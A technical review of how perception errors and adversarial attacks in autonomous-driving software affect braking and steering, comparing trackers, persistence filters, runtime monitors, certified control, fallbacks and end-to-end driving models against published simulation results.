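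Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames reduced false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent. This rule would offer much less protection against an attacker who could sustain a false detection for longer. Slowing down when perception became unstable reduced collisions caused by vehicles disappearing from perception from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent of highway runs, but increased travel time by 6.8 per cent.

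These percentages measure how simple controllers respond to an error, not how often an attacker could cause one. The researchers inserted the errors into the detector's output instead of reproducing physical attacks, and they applied no filtering at that stage. They don't name the simulator or say how many runs contained errors.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Emergency braking was set to trigger at a time to collision of 1.2 seconds, yet it activated in 6.1 per cent of the runs without errors, where the shortest time to collision was 1.6 seconds. The preprint also reports that emergency braking in those runs reached at most 6.0 m/s², but later that 4.8 per cent of baseline events exceeded 6.5 m/s². The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, though the kinds of failure are plausible.

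### Stronger attacks on end-to-end models

*Beyond Crash* (2026) provides the best recent evidence that attacks can control a whole journey. In closed-loop simulation, its attack diverted cars to a destination the attacker chose on 34 of 39 routes. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on a small model car. The attack targeted end-to-end driving agents, so the results don't show that it would get past a separate tracker and planner.

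*Off the Rails* (2026) tested end-to-end planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, and found weaker effects from physical patches. One planner's performance fell by no more than 3.3 per cent with patches, but much further when the researchers altered the images digitally. Another planner's fell by 10.2 per cent on a single drive, where the patches mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent a car off the road.

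### Defences against attacks

Defences can block an error at different steps. Some lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes false reflections harder to insert. Other defences check for detections that flicker, labels that don't fit the scene, or objects that move in physically implausible ways. These checks exploit how hard it is for an attacker to keep an error both precise and continuous.

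An early defence acted on planning and control as well as perception. In 2021, OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steered along a weighted average of the left lane line, the right lane line and a path predicted by its neural network. The weights were the network's confidence scores, so those scores directly affected steering.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues, in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, tested OpenPilot with a misleading patch on the road. Near the patch, confidence in both lane lines fell and the planner gave more weight to the predicted path. That path bent to one side, and the simulated car left its lane.

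Their defence treats the fall in confidence as a warning. A second network estimates the uncertainty in the lane lines, and the planner uses it to calculate a more cautious path. If the confidence scores for the left and right lines are $c_l$ and $c_r$, the combined confidence is

$$c = c_l + c_r - c_l c_r$$

The defence gives OpenPilot's original path a weight of $c$ and the cautious path a weight of $1-c$. If both scores are 0.3, $c$ is 0.51, so the original path still has about half the weight. It also slows the car and can reuse the most confident perception output from the last 0.35 seconds.

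In closed-loop simulation at 20 m/s, the defence reduced the car's largest sideways deviation from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres, which kept it in its lane. The improvement ranged from 55 to 91 per cent across versions and positions of the patch.

Jiao and colleagues tested only one type of attack and did not adapt it to their defence. A patch that misled the network without lowering its confidence would not trigger the defence. Because the car brakes when confidence is low, an attacker who only wanted to slow it down might not need to mislead its steering.

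## How can the link be loosened, and what does that cost?

Designers can weaken the link between a wrong label and the car's movement at several points, from the tracker to a separate monitor that controls the brakes. Most of these measures add delay or cause extra braking, and some depend on a fallback manoeuvre that has its own dangers.

### Keeping the tracking history when the label changes

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. This helps because a tracker that starts again at every new label can't reliably tell a walking person from a standing one for the first few frames. If each measured position is typically off by 10 centimetres, a speed calculated from two frames a tenth of a second apart is typically off by roughly 1.4 m/s, which is walking pace. With positions a full second apart, the error falls to roughly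 0.14 m/s.

To keep the history, the tracker links boxes by position and movement, and stores the label as one property of the track. However, it may link the wrong boxes. If a person steps out from behind a parked car and the tracker adds the new box to the car's track, the person's speed estimate starts from the car's history of standing still. If each new speed estimate is 80 per cent old value and 20 per cent new measurement, someone walking at 1.4 m/s appears to be moving at only 0.7 m/s after three frames. A sudden change of label can indicate this error, so the tracker could keep the history but briefly treat the speed as less certain.

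This measure probably has the smallest downside, but it isn't enough by itself. In the Tempe crash, the predictor also made errors while the label was stable.

### Braking for occupied space

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, put this argument in mathematical form. If $O_1, \dots, O_M$ are the areas that obstacles occupy and $x_t$ is the car's position at time $t$, the car avoids a collision as long as

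$$x_t \notin O_1 \cup O_2 \cup \dots \cup O_M$$

at every moment. Only the combined area matters, so the software needs neither the labels nor the boundaries between objects. It does need a strict limit on how far it can overestimate distance, because an obstacle that seems farther away than it is may leave too little room to stop. Bansal and colleagues accept that labels help with prediction and smooth driving.

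*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) similarly argues that simple braking decisions in automated rail vehicles should depend on whether something is there rather than what it is, because machine-learned obstacle classifiers are not ready for licensing. It uses plain cubes with edges of 0.5 to 3 metres as obstacles.

A vehicle that brakes for anything occupying space may brake needlessly, for example for a plastic bag. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a lidar-based braking monitor that uses size instead of class. It ignores anything below a minimum size, and the minimum is larger for objects that don't touch the ground. The monitor should therefore ignore some windblown litter, but it could also ignore the end of a pole sticking out from a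 lorry.

The shape of the monitored area also affects when the car brakes. Pan and colleagues calculate the strip of road that the car's body will sweep over, including the extra width it needs in a bend. In simulations with a stationary cylinder at the outer edge of the path, a car that monitored a simpler four-sided area detected the cylinder every time, but too late to avoid a collision in 36.1 per cent of trials. When it monitored the calculated strip, it stopped in time in every trial.

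Position alone gives little warning of someone walking into the car's path. A person walking at 1.4 m/s reaches the middle of a two-metre-wide path 0.7 seconds after crossing its edge. In that time, a car at 72 km/h covers 14 metres, but it needs about 29 metres to stop at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h, it covers about 6 metres and needs about 5 to stop, not counting any delay. Pan and colleagues designed their monitor for speeds of 3 to 30 km/h, where this kind of braking works best. The monitor also estimates each object's speed once it has tracked the object for long enough, so it can brake earlier for someone approaching and ignore someone who will be clear in time.

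### Persistence filters

The benefit of waiting for several frames, as a persistence filter does, depends almost entirely on whether false detections come singly or in runs.

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1 per cent of them contain a false obstacle. If every detection triggers the brakes, 360 frames an hour do so. A filter that requires three detections in a row reduces this to

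$$36{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 0.036$$

an hour if the errors are independent, or about one every 28 hours. But suppose that each false detection has a 0.9 probability of continuing into the next frame. The number is then

$$36{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.9^2 \approx 292$$

In that case, the filter removes less than a fifth of the triggering frames. The false frames form about 36 episodes an hour, with an average length of ten frames, and 29 of these episodes last long enough to pass the filter. To let through only about one an hour, the filter would have to wait for 35 frames in a row. That would delay braking by 3.4 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 68 metres.

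Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. In the simulated lidar attacks described earlier, a three-frame rule prevented most but not all false emergency braking.

The three-frame filter adds at least 0.2 seconds before the car brakes for a real obstacle, or 4 metres at 20 m/s. A car braking at 7 m/s² that would otherwise have stopped just short of the obstacle would hit it at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). That assumes the detector finds the obstacle in every frame. If it finds it in only half of them, at random, the car waits an average of 14 frames for three detections in a row, compared with two frames without the filter. The car travels another 24 metres in those extra 1.2 seconds. The filter therefore adds the most delay in fog or low light, where detections are intermittent. Accepting three detections in any five frames would shorten the wait but let more false alarms through.

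Designers can also make exceptions for urgent cases. Pan and colleagues' monitor scans ten times a second. Before it has a stable track of an object, it brakes only if the object blocks the path in two scans in a row, or three if it is acting on a predicted collision. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels about 0.8 metres during each additional scan. But the monitor can brake after a single scan if an untracked object is already very close and wide enough to block much of the path. This exception is sensible for real obstacles, but it also means that a large, close phantom triggers the brakes immediately.

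### Can a manoeuvre be safer than the percepts behind it?

A persistence filter checks for agreement between frames, but software can also check for agreement within one frame. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) applies this idea to guard conditions, which are logical conditions that must hold before a car makes a risky manoeuvre. In its example, a car may swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle only if something blocks its own lane and nothing is coming the other way. The car checks this condition using percepts, which are individual reports such as "there is a tyre in this cell of the grid".

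In their simplified example, the car checks 15 cells of road for a flat obstacle. Obstacles matter only if they cover six cells, because the car can drive over or around smaller ones. The car could treat the lane as blocked if it detects an obstacle in any cell, or only if it detects one in at least $k$ cells, where $k$ is no more than six. With perfect perception, both rules always give the same result, because a relevant obstacle fills six cells and an empty road has no filled cells.

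With imperfect perception, they can give very different results. Fränzle and Hein assume that each cell reports a real obstacle 85 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent of the time:

| Cells required | False alarms on an empty road | Real obstacles detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

Requiring six cells cuts false alarms to about a sixteenth, well below the 20 per cent error rate of a single cell. But the rule misses about one real obstacle in six in a given frame. That may be acceptable if the car can brake instead of swerving.

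This kind of rule also tolerates some wrong labels. Any type of obstacle satisfies the condition, so it doesn't matter if the classifier confuses a tyre with other debris. But requiring many cells to agree would be dangerous in the check for oncoming traffic, because a single missed motorcycle can make the swerve deadly. Fränzle and Hein treat the choice of guard condition as an optimisation problem, in which a solver looks for the version that allows the most justified manoeuvres while keeping unjustified ones below a limit that society accepts. They had not finished implementing the method and reported no experiments.

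The figures in the table depend on the cells making independent errors. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that neighbouring cells will often be wrong together, but expect a similar benefit, which seems too optimistic. If glare affected all 15 cells together, the false-alarm rate would stay at 20 per cent however many cells the rule required. Fränzle and Hein also suggest that the results improve exponentially with a finer grid, but smaller cells are even more likely to share an error.

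### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

Software can assume that its perception is wrong in the most dangerous plausible way, instead of waiting for agreement. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, developed such a method for a simulated car that follows another vehicle and stays in its lane.

Before the car drives, a neural network is trained on pairs of true states and perception outputs collected in different kinds of weather. It learns which true states could have produced each output. During the drive, the software samples a set of these states and gives the controller the riskiest one from which the car can still stay safe. For example, if perception reports a gap of 30 metres and the set runs from 22 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if the gap were 22 metres.

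Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With ordinary perception, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane, all of them in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe (73 per cent), and the corrected runs took an average of 2.8 per cent longer than runs with perfect perception.

The method comes with a proof of safety, which rests on three assumptions:

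- The controller is safe when perception is perfect.
- The true state is always in the set of plausible states.
- Any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

The controllers met the first condition in all 54 scenarios. But in separate test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. At ten frames a second, the set would omit the true state almost once a second.

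Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to these gaps, but the controller also seems to have mattered. All three steering methods faced the same roads and weather, yet nine of the 12 failures occurred with one method and none with the simplest. Some controllers may cope better when the estimate is wrong.

The third assumption is reasonable with only one vehicle in front. It fails more easily in traffic, because braking for the shortest plausible gap may cause a crash with a car behind. The method corrects distances and angles but not class labels, so extending it to a misclassified pedestrian would require a set of plausible classes. The riskiest class isn't always obvious, because a pedestrian may stop suddenly in the road but a cyclist may get there sooner.

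### Limiting how far one signal can move the car

A cap on steering works much like the cap on braking discussed earlier. Suppose a false obstacle makes the car steer to one side for 0.3 seconds. If sideways acceleration is limited to 1 m/s², the car moves 4.5 centimetres in that time. If the limit is 4 m/s², it moves 18 centimetres and is moving sideways at 1.2 m/s when the false obstacle disappears.

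The lower limit also slows a real evasive manoeuvre. The quickest way to move a distance $d$ sideways and finish with no sideways speed is to accelerate for half the time and decelerate for the other half, which takes

$$t = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{a}}$$

seconds at a sideways acceleration of $a$. To move 2 metres, the car needs 2.8 seconds at 1 m/s² and 1.4 seconds at 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it travels 57 metres in the first case and 28 metres in the second.

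A graded limit can make up for some of the delay a persistence filter adds. Suppose the first detection triggers gentle braking at 2 m/s² and the third triggers hard braking at 7 m/s². At 20 m/s, the gentle braking recovers about 1.2 of the 4 metres lost to the filter, if the brakes respond immediately. If the detection disappears after one frame, the car has slowed by only about 0.2 m/s.

Designers also have to decide how quickly a command should end. A slow release can prolong an error, as the rate limit did on Qantas flight 72, but a quick one can end a necessary command too early if the detector loses a real pedestrian for one frame.

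Another option is to restrict the type of command. Pan and colleagues' monitor can brake but cannot steer, so a false alarm cannot send the car into the next lane. But it can only brake fully or not at all, so a driver following closely could still hit the car.

### Why a simple monitor is hard to build

A runtime monitor can catch errors that all of these measures miss, provided it doesn't share the main system's perception. But if the monitor can brake on its own, its needless stops add to the planner's. If the planner stops the car needlessly once every 100 hours and the monitor does so once every 20, passengers experience six times as many needless stops as they would without the monitor.

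*Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues, 2020) argues that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be verifiable, honest and sound at once. A verifiable monitor is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works, an honest one intervenes only when necessary, and a sound one prevents collisions across a wide range of normal conditions.

A simple lidar monitor could brake whenever more than a certain share of its laser pulses came back from nearby. But snowflakes also reflect pulses, and if engineers set the share high enough to ignore them, the monitor might also ignore a motorcycle. Telling the two apart would require more sophisticated perception, which would be much harder to verify.

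### Certified control

In Chow and colleagues' solution, the main software does the difficult perception and must prove its conclusion to the monitor. Before each action, it sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can't forge them.

For the car to continue straight ahead, for example, the main software filters out reflections from snow and selects lidar points that lie beyond the car's stopping distance. Each point shows that the laser travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points cover the width and height of the lane, include every relevant row of the scan, and leave no horizontal gap that is too wide. If the main software misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and removes its points, a gap remains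 and the monitor rejects the certificate.

The same check would catch a person labelled "litter", because the certificate contains no class labels and the person would block the laser. The check would also reject a path blocked by a paper bag. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can't distinguish a bag from a falling rock of the same size.

The check can't rule out obstacles narrower than the permitted gap, which widens with distance. In one example, the gap is 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres and 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At 96 metres, the check can therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. At the same proportion, the gap at 40 metres would be about 38 centimetres, which might hide a person standing side-on. The check also covers only the lane ahead, so it doesn't react to someone walking towards the lane until they reach it.

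Chow and colleagues tested the lidar check on a one-tenth-scale car. They dropped confetti to imitate snow and used plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted and rejected the certificates correctly. It had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produced the certificates.

They also designed a certificate for lane markings, which includes the camera image and the proposed lane lines. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives with OpenPilot, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, which OpenPilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. But it also rejected lines that were faded or hidden by other cars. Each check took an average of 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too long for a production car.

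Engineers still have to trust the sensors, the low-level controller, the brakes and steering, and the monitor. In a version that combines camera and lidar data, they also have to trust the main software's estimate of where the ground is. The small-scale tests show that the checks can work, but give little indication of how often a real car would brake needlessly. Each certificate is also checked separately, so one poor frame is enough to cause a rejection. Chow and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several frames, which would bring back the delay of a persistence filter.

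### A second obstacle detector

Bansal and colleagues take the more conventional approach of giving the monitor its own perception. They call the general architecture synergistic redundancy. A mission layer, such as Apollo, does all the normal driving, while a simpler safety layer looks for obstacles the mission layer has missed. If the safety layer finds one that the car might hit, it overrides the mission layer and brakes.

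The safety layer detects obstacles from the geometry of the lidar points, without a neural network. It starts from a point on the ground and treats a sharp change in slope, by default more than 10 degrees, as a sign that the next point lies on an obstacle. Because the algorithm follows fixed rules, Bansal and colleagues can calculate how tall an object must be for the algorithm to detect it at a given distance. They combine this with the car's braking ability to derive a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time, which was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) in their simulation.

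They then simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle from different distances and speeds, with 800 runs for each version of the system. In some versions, they hid the obstacle from the mission layer. Below the speed limit, the safety layer produced the same outcomes as braking fully from the start. The results support the guarantee for this type of obstacle. However, the car stopped behind the obstacle instead of passing it, and false detections sometimes made it brake unnecessarily.

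The guarantee also requires at least one lidar beam to hit the ground in front of the obstacle, and the beams that hit the obstacle to return a strong enough signal. The researchers' rule of thumb is that haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog. If the main system also relies on lidar, these conditions shorten the range of both layers at the same time.

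A more serious weakness of the design is that the safety layer intervenes only when the mission layer has missed an obstacle, so it probably wouldn't act if the mission layer detected a person but gave them the wrong label. If a deer jumps into the road and the mission layer detects it, for example, the safety layer withdraws its brake command, even if that leads to a collision. Bansal and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the safety layer can't judge which is safer.

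Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as one of the accidents that motivated their work, saying that the changing labels led the software to ignore the pedestrian. But Uber's software did detect an object and mainly got its label and path wrong, so the safety layer might not have found any missed object. The car was also travelling slightly faster than the guarantee covers.

Pan and colleagues' monitor doesn't have this weakness, because it can brake whether or not the main system has detected the object. It also has its own lidar, mounted low at the front of the car. But it gets the planned path from the main system, so if the car doesn't follow that path, the monitor may check the wrong part of the road.

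### When the fallback is unsafe

Even a monitor that detects every error needs a safe response, and the simplest is to stop. *ADAPT* (2025) describes an autonomous forklift for construction sites that stops and waits for an operator whenever its lidar detects an object of any class in its path. That is reasonable on a site with staff nearby. Stopping on a motorway is riskier, because a driver approaching the stopped car at 108 km/h needs about 94 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s².

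Some systems look for a better option before stopping. The one in *AutoAgent0* (2026) searches for a recovery path and checks it before using it. If no path passes, the car brakes, and braking doesn't have to pass the same check. Braking is therefore the response with the least evidence that it is safe, although it is hard to see what else the car could do.

Better detection may not help if the fallback is too weak. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most of the remaining failures happened after the monitor had triggered the fallback. Dense traffic and awkward routes often left the car unable to recover. In these failures the car did not complete its planned trip, though it did not necessarily crash, but the same problem arises when a monitor triggers too late to prevent a collision.

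A car can also keep driving with simpler perception. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes switching from AI-based perception to a conventional, rule-based version when a monitor finds a problem. The car avoids stopping in traffic but then depends on perception that may be less capable, possibly in the same conditions that caused the problem.

No single fallback is safe in every situation. Stopping was the right response for the Cruise car with a pedestrian underneath it, while pulling over would be better for a car that breaks down in a fast lane. A car with several fallbacks has to choose between them, and that choice may depend on the perception that has just failed, as it did in the Cruise crash.

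## Do end-to-end driving models remove the problem?

End-to-end driving models remove the hard label that one program passes to the next, but the car's path still depends on how the network interprets each object. If the network misreads a pedestrian, it can plan a path through the person, and engineers have fewer places to catch the error.

### From camera images to waypoints

An end-to-end model is a neural network that turns sensor data into a trajectory or a driving command. Developers can train its parts together. PilotNet, one of the simplest, turns images from a front camera directly into steering commands. Newer models usually produce waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed times. UniAD, a research model from 2023, plans six of them, half a second apart. A conventional controller starts to follow the path, and the network plans again when new images arrive.

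*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes how UniAD keeps many of the tasks of a modular stack. It has components that track objects, map the road, forecast movement and predict which ground will be occupied. The network produces these outputs from features, which are lists of numbers it has learned to compute, and the planner reads those features. A final step moves the planned waypoints away from ground that the model predicts will be occupied.

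PilotNet has no such internal tasks. VaVAM, a newer model, plans with a network that its developers first trained to generate driving video. Neither produces a list of objects, so there is no class label to get wrong. But an image of a person carrying cardboard can still produce features that resemble those of litter, and the car can then make the same driving error as it would after a misclassification. In UniAD, an engineer can at least check whether the model detected the person.

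### Why train everything together?

A modular stack that passes on only the top label loses the less likely classes, such as the child in the earlier plastic-bag example. The features in an end-to-end model can carry all the possibilities, along with details that have no class of their own, such as an unusual way of moving. But they may leave some of this out, because the network keeps whatever reduced its errors in training.

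Joint training can also concentrate on the errors that affect driving. Let $\theta$ be the settings of the perception layers, $z$ the features they produce, $\tau$ the planned trajectory and $L$ the planning error. Training adjusts $\theta$ according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau}\,\frac{\partial \tau}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

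The middle factor is how much the plan changes when the features change. It is close to zero for a parked car far from the route, so training on the planning error hardly corrects mistakes about that car. It can be large for a pedestrian straight ahead. Training a detector on its own may penalize mistakes about the car and the pedestrian equally.

The weakness of this argument is that $L$ usually does not measure the harm a plan would do. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded human drivers, so $L$ is the distance from the human's path. A plan that ends one metre too far left gets the same loss whether that puts the car on empty road or against a lorry. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, add that the usual training loss gives more influence to distant waypoints than to near ones. *CriticalScenes*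 (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) points out that emergencies are also rare in the recordings. If the recordings show nobody pushing a bicycle across a dark road, training does not penalise a bad plan caused by misclassifying such a person.

### When the error stays inside the network

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a case where UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car. A monitor added to predict collisions from UniAD's internal features also missed the danger, because those features contained no information about the bus. The emergency brake with a shared classifier failed in the same way.

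Detecting an object doesn't guarantee a safe plan either. In another scene from the same work, UniAD detected a road user coming from the side but still planned to go straight on. *Challenger* (2025) reviews crashes by UniAD and another end-to-end model, SparseDrive. Some crashes followed a wrong forecast, but in others the plan was unsafe even though the forecasts were reasonably accurate. A conventional planner with an explicit collision check would normally reject such a plan, but a learned planner may give the forecast too little weight.

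A modular interface also makes faults easier to locate. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a modular system failed in four of eight real-world runs of one scenario. When the researchers gave its planner the true obstacle positions instead of the perceived ones, the system completed every run, so the fault was in perception. This test can't be run on PilotNet because it has no interface where obstacle positions could be replaced.

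### Open-loop and closed-loop results

Open-loop tests, which compare a model's plans with a recorded human drive, provide little evidence about whether the model uses its perception at all. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an earlier finding that removing the perception input left the usual open-loop scores almost unchanged, because the car's own speed and motion were enough to predict most of the human driver's path.

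Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues found a further problem when they ran VaVAM on 34 scenes in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic camera images from recorded drives. Plans from runs with a collision were closer to the human driver's path (a median of 1.2 metres away) than plans from completed runs (2.0 metres). One possible reason is that HUGSIM inserts cars the human driver never met, so copying the human's path can lead straight into one. A run that ends early also gives the car less time to drift from the recorded route.

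The researchers then placed a correction layer called ECO between the model and the controller. It keeps the last waypoint and the car's recent positions fixed, and moves the waypoints between them to remove jumps and sharp turns. With ECO, the share of waypoints that broke a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning fell from 44 per cent to zero for VaVAM and from 16 per cent to zero for UniAD.

ECO changed the average distance from the human path by only 3 centimetres, and for UniAD the distance grew. But VaVAM's driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100, and UniAD's rose from 27.8 to 37.3. The score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time to collision and driving comfortably.

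Small flaws can have large effects because they accumulate in closed loop. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the car misses its intended position by 5 centimetres every quarter of a second. In an open-loop test, the error stays at 5 centimetres. In closed loop, 20 such errors in the same direction add up to a metre in five seconds. If the directions are random, they typically add up to about 22 centimetres. The camera images then look less like the training data, which can make the next plan worse.

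Much of the gain, however, was in comfort. On a larger set of 185 scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. In a second simulator that doesn't score comfort, the share of VaVAM's runs with an at-fault collision fell from 18.0 to 15.2 per cent, so the safety benefit seems real but modest.

These results don't show how often misclassification causes a crash. ECO ignores other road users and can't add a stop that the model did not plan. If UniAD misreads a pedestrian and plans to drive through them, ECO smooths the path but doesn't move its endpoint. The gains were also largest in the easy scenes, where HUGSIM inserts no other cars. VaVAM gained 36.2 points in those scenes and only 1.2 in the hard ones.

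### Did the models detect the cars they hit?

Theocharous and colleagues measured detection and collisions in the same simulator, NeuroNCAP, which puts another vehicle on a collision course with the car. SparseDrive detected that vehicle in 93.5 per cent of the observations in which it was visible and 5 to 35 metres away, and UniAD in 91.5 per cent. Yet SparseDrive crashed in 52.7 per cent of its 2,000 runs and UniAD in 66.7 per cent.

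That doesn't rule out perception errors as a cause of the crashes. A detection counted if its centre was within 2 metres of the vehicle's true centre, even if the estimated speed or heading was wrong. The missed observations may also have been concentrated in the runs that ended in a crash.

Retraining gives stronger evidence that SparseDrive's planner was at fault. The researchers kept the perception layers fixed and trained both models on 100 artificial near-collisions with collision-free responses. SparseDrive's collision rate fell to 28.2 per cent, but UniAD's fell only to 65.2 per cent. In open-loop tests on 20 held-out scenarios, however, UniAD's position error three seconds ahead shrank from 16.8 to 2.0 metres, while SparseDrive's grew from 2.0 to 2.4 metres.

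The researchers also gave SparseDrive nine more candidate trajectories, but adding them without retraining raised its collision rate to 57.0 per cent. The 28.2 per cent figure probably makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because they kept the version from the point in training when closed-loop performance peaked.

*Look* separated perception from planning by replacing only UniAD's planner. Sixteen planners built from standard search and optimisation methods received UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road masks, but not its internal features. In 436 HUGSIM scenarios, nine scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and the best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8.

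The learned planner had richer information, but the best textbook planner drove better using only the finished outputs. At least in UniAD's case, this counts against the main argument for joint training, although a stronger learned planner might make better use of the features.

UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using UniAD's perception, so Look attributes those crashes to the original planner. The perception may still have been wrong in ways that the textbook planner could handle. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be perception, planning or both. Look suggests repeating the test with the simulator's true object positions to find out.

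The textbook planner did no better against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD did not forecast the turn. The wrong forecast affected both planners, much as it would in a modular stack. HUGSIM inserts only cars, so the experiment doesn't cover errors about pedestrians or cyclists.

### Safety layers around learned planners

Some 2026 systems add a layer that does take other road users into account. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CLRE. It generates variations of the learned plan, rejects any that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position, and chooses the best of the rest. If it rejects them all, the car follows the centre of its route.

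CLRE also uses a forward radar to limit speed. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, braking of 4 m/s² and a margin of 2 metres, the highest permitted speed $v$ for an object at distance $d$ satisfies

$$0.4v + \frac{v^2}{8} = d - 2$$

For an object 20 metres ahead that the car is approaching, the limit is 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

The clearance test uses the learned model's own forecasts, so it leaves out any pedestrian the model misses. The radar limit still works in that case because it depends on different information. On 36 routes, the full system had 10 collisions, compared with 17 without the clearance test and 16 without the layer that contains the radar limit and smoother braking.

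CLRE considers only the most likely forecast for each road user and discards the rest, as a modular stack does when it passes on only the top label. Keeping the less likely forecasts would leave the car without an acceptable plan too often. When Hu and colleagues required clearance from every forecast with a probability of at least 0.1, the share of moments with no acceptable plan doubled from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent.

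*AutoAgent0*, whose search for recovery paths was one of the fallbacks described earlier, has its own detector. The researchers tested the system on SparseDriveV2, a camera-only planner, using a benchmark of ordinary and unusual driving situations called Fail2Drive. They added its parts one at a time:

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
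| With rule-based checks on each plan | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with true scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The checks prevented most collisions but often left the car with no better option than to stop. Recovery planning got it moving again but also led to more collisions. Replacing the detected scene with the true one removed about two-fifths of the remaining failures, so better perception would still help a great deal.

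Some of the improvement comes from an extra sensor, because the added detector uses lidar as well as cameras. The detector comes from another driving model, BridgeDrive, and was trained further on pedestrians and static obstacles. BridgeDrive alone succeeded on 85.0 per cent of routes, slightly more than SparseDriveV2 with the whole safety layer.

The main results for the three layers come from different benchmarks, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable:

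| Layer and model | Test | Driving score | Collision measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECO with VaVAM | HUGSIM, 185 scenes | 18.1 to 31.0 | Avoidance mark: 52 to 54 |
| ECO with UniAD | HUGSIM, 185 scenes | 26.8 to 32.4 | Avoidance mark: 69 to 72 |
| CLRE with VAD | Bench2Drive, 220 routes | 42.3 to 55.9 | Collisions: 117 to 97 |
| AutoAgent0 with SparseDriveV2 | Fail2Drive | 66.5 to 80.0 | Collisions per route: 0.445 to 0.145 |

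ECO takes about 21 milliseconds per plan, which is fast enough for a car. CLRE adds about 100 milliseconds to the 132 that VAD, another end-to-end model, already needs, but the simulator is meant to receive a command every 50 milliseconds. The simulator pauses until the command arrives, while traffic on a real road would keep moving. Recovery decisions in AutoAgent0 take seconds.

### Modular and end-to-end systems under the same fault

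There seems to be no published test that gives a modular stack and an end-to-end model the same misclassification and compares how they drive. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, come closest, with lost camera frames instead of wrong labels. They report tests of a modular stack and PilotNet, both connected to a driving simulator, in which the systems had to get through a sharp bend:

| Camera frames lost | Modular stack: success rate | PilotNet: success rate |
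|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.00% | 98.39% |
| 2% | 99.58% | 98.39% |
| 5% | 96.25% | 92.58% |
| 10% | 88.75% | 84.60% |

The modular stack did better at every level of missing frames, but it was already slightly ahead at 1 per cent. Between 1 and 10 per cent, its success rate fell by 11.3 percentage points, only slightly less than PilotNet's 13.8. Yuan and Kurdahi were testing a method for generating fault scenarios, not ranking the two designs. They chose PilotNet as a simple example of end-to-end driving, and it was built mainly for keeping in lane, so the result is weak evidence about UniAD or newer models.

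A lost frame also differs from a misread one because software can detect a missing frame and rely on earlier data, but a frame in which it mistakes a person for litter looks normal. To compare how the two designs handle that error, researchers would have to start with the images, because PilotNet has no label to change. They could show both systems the same person carrying the same sheet of cardboard and record when each car brakes or steers away. They could then check the label in the modular stack, but in PilotNet only the steering would show the error.
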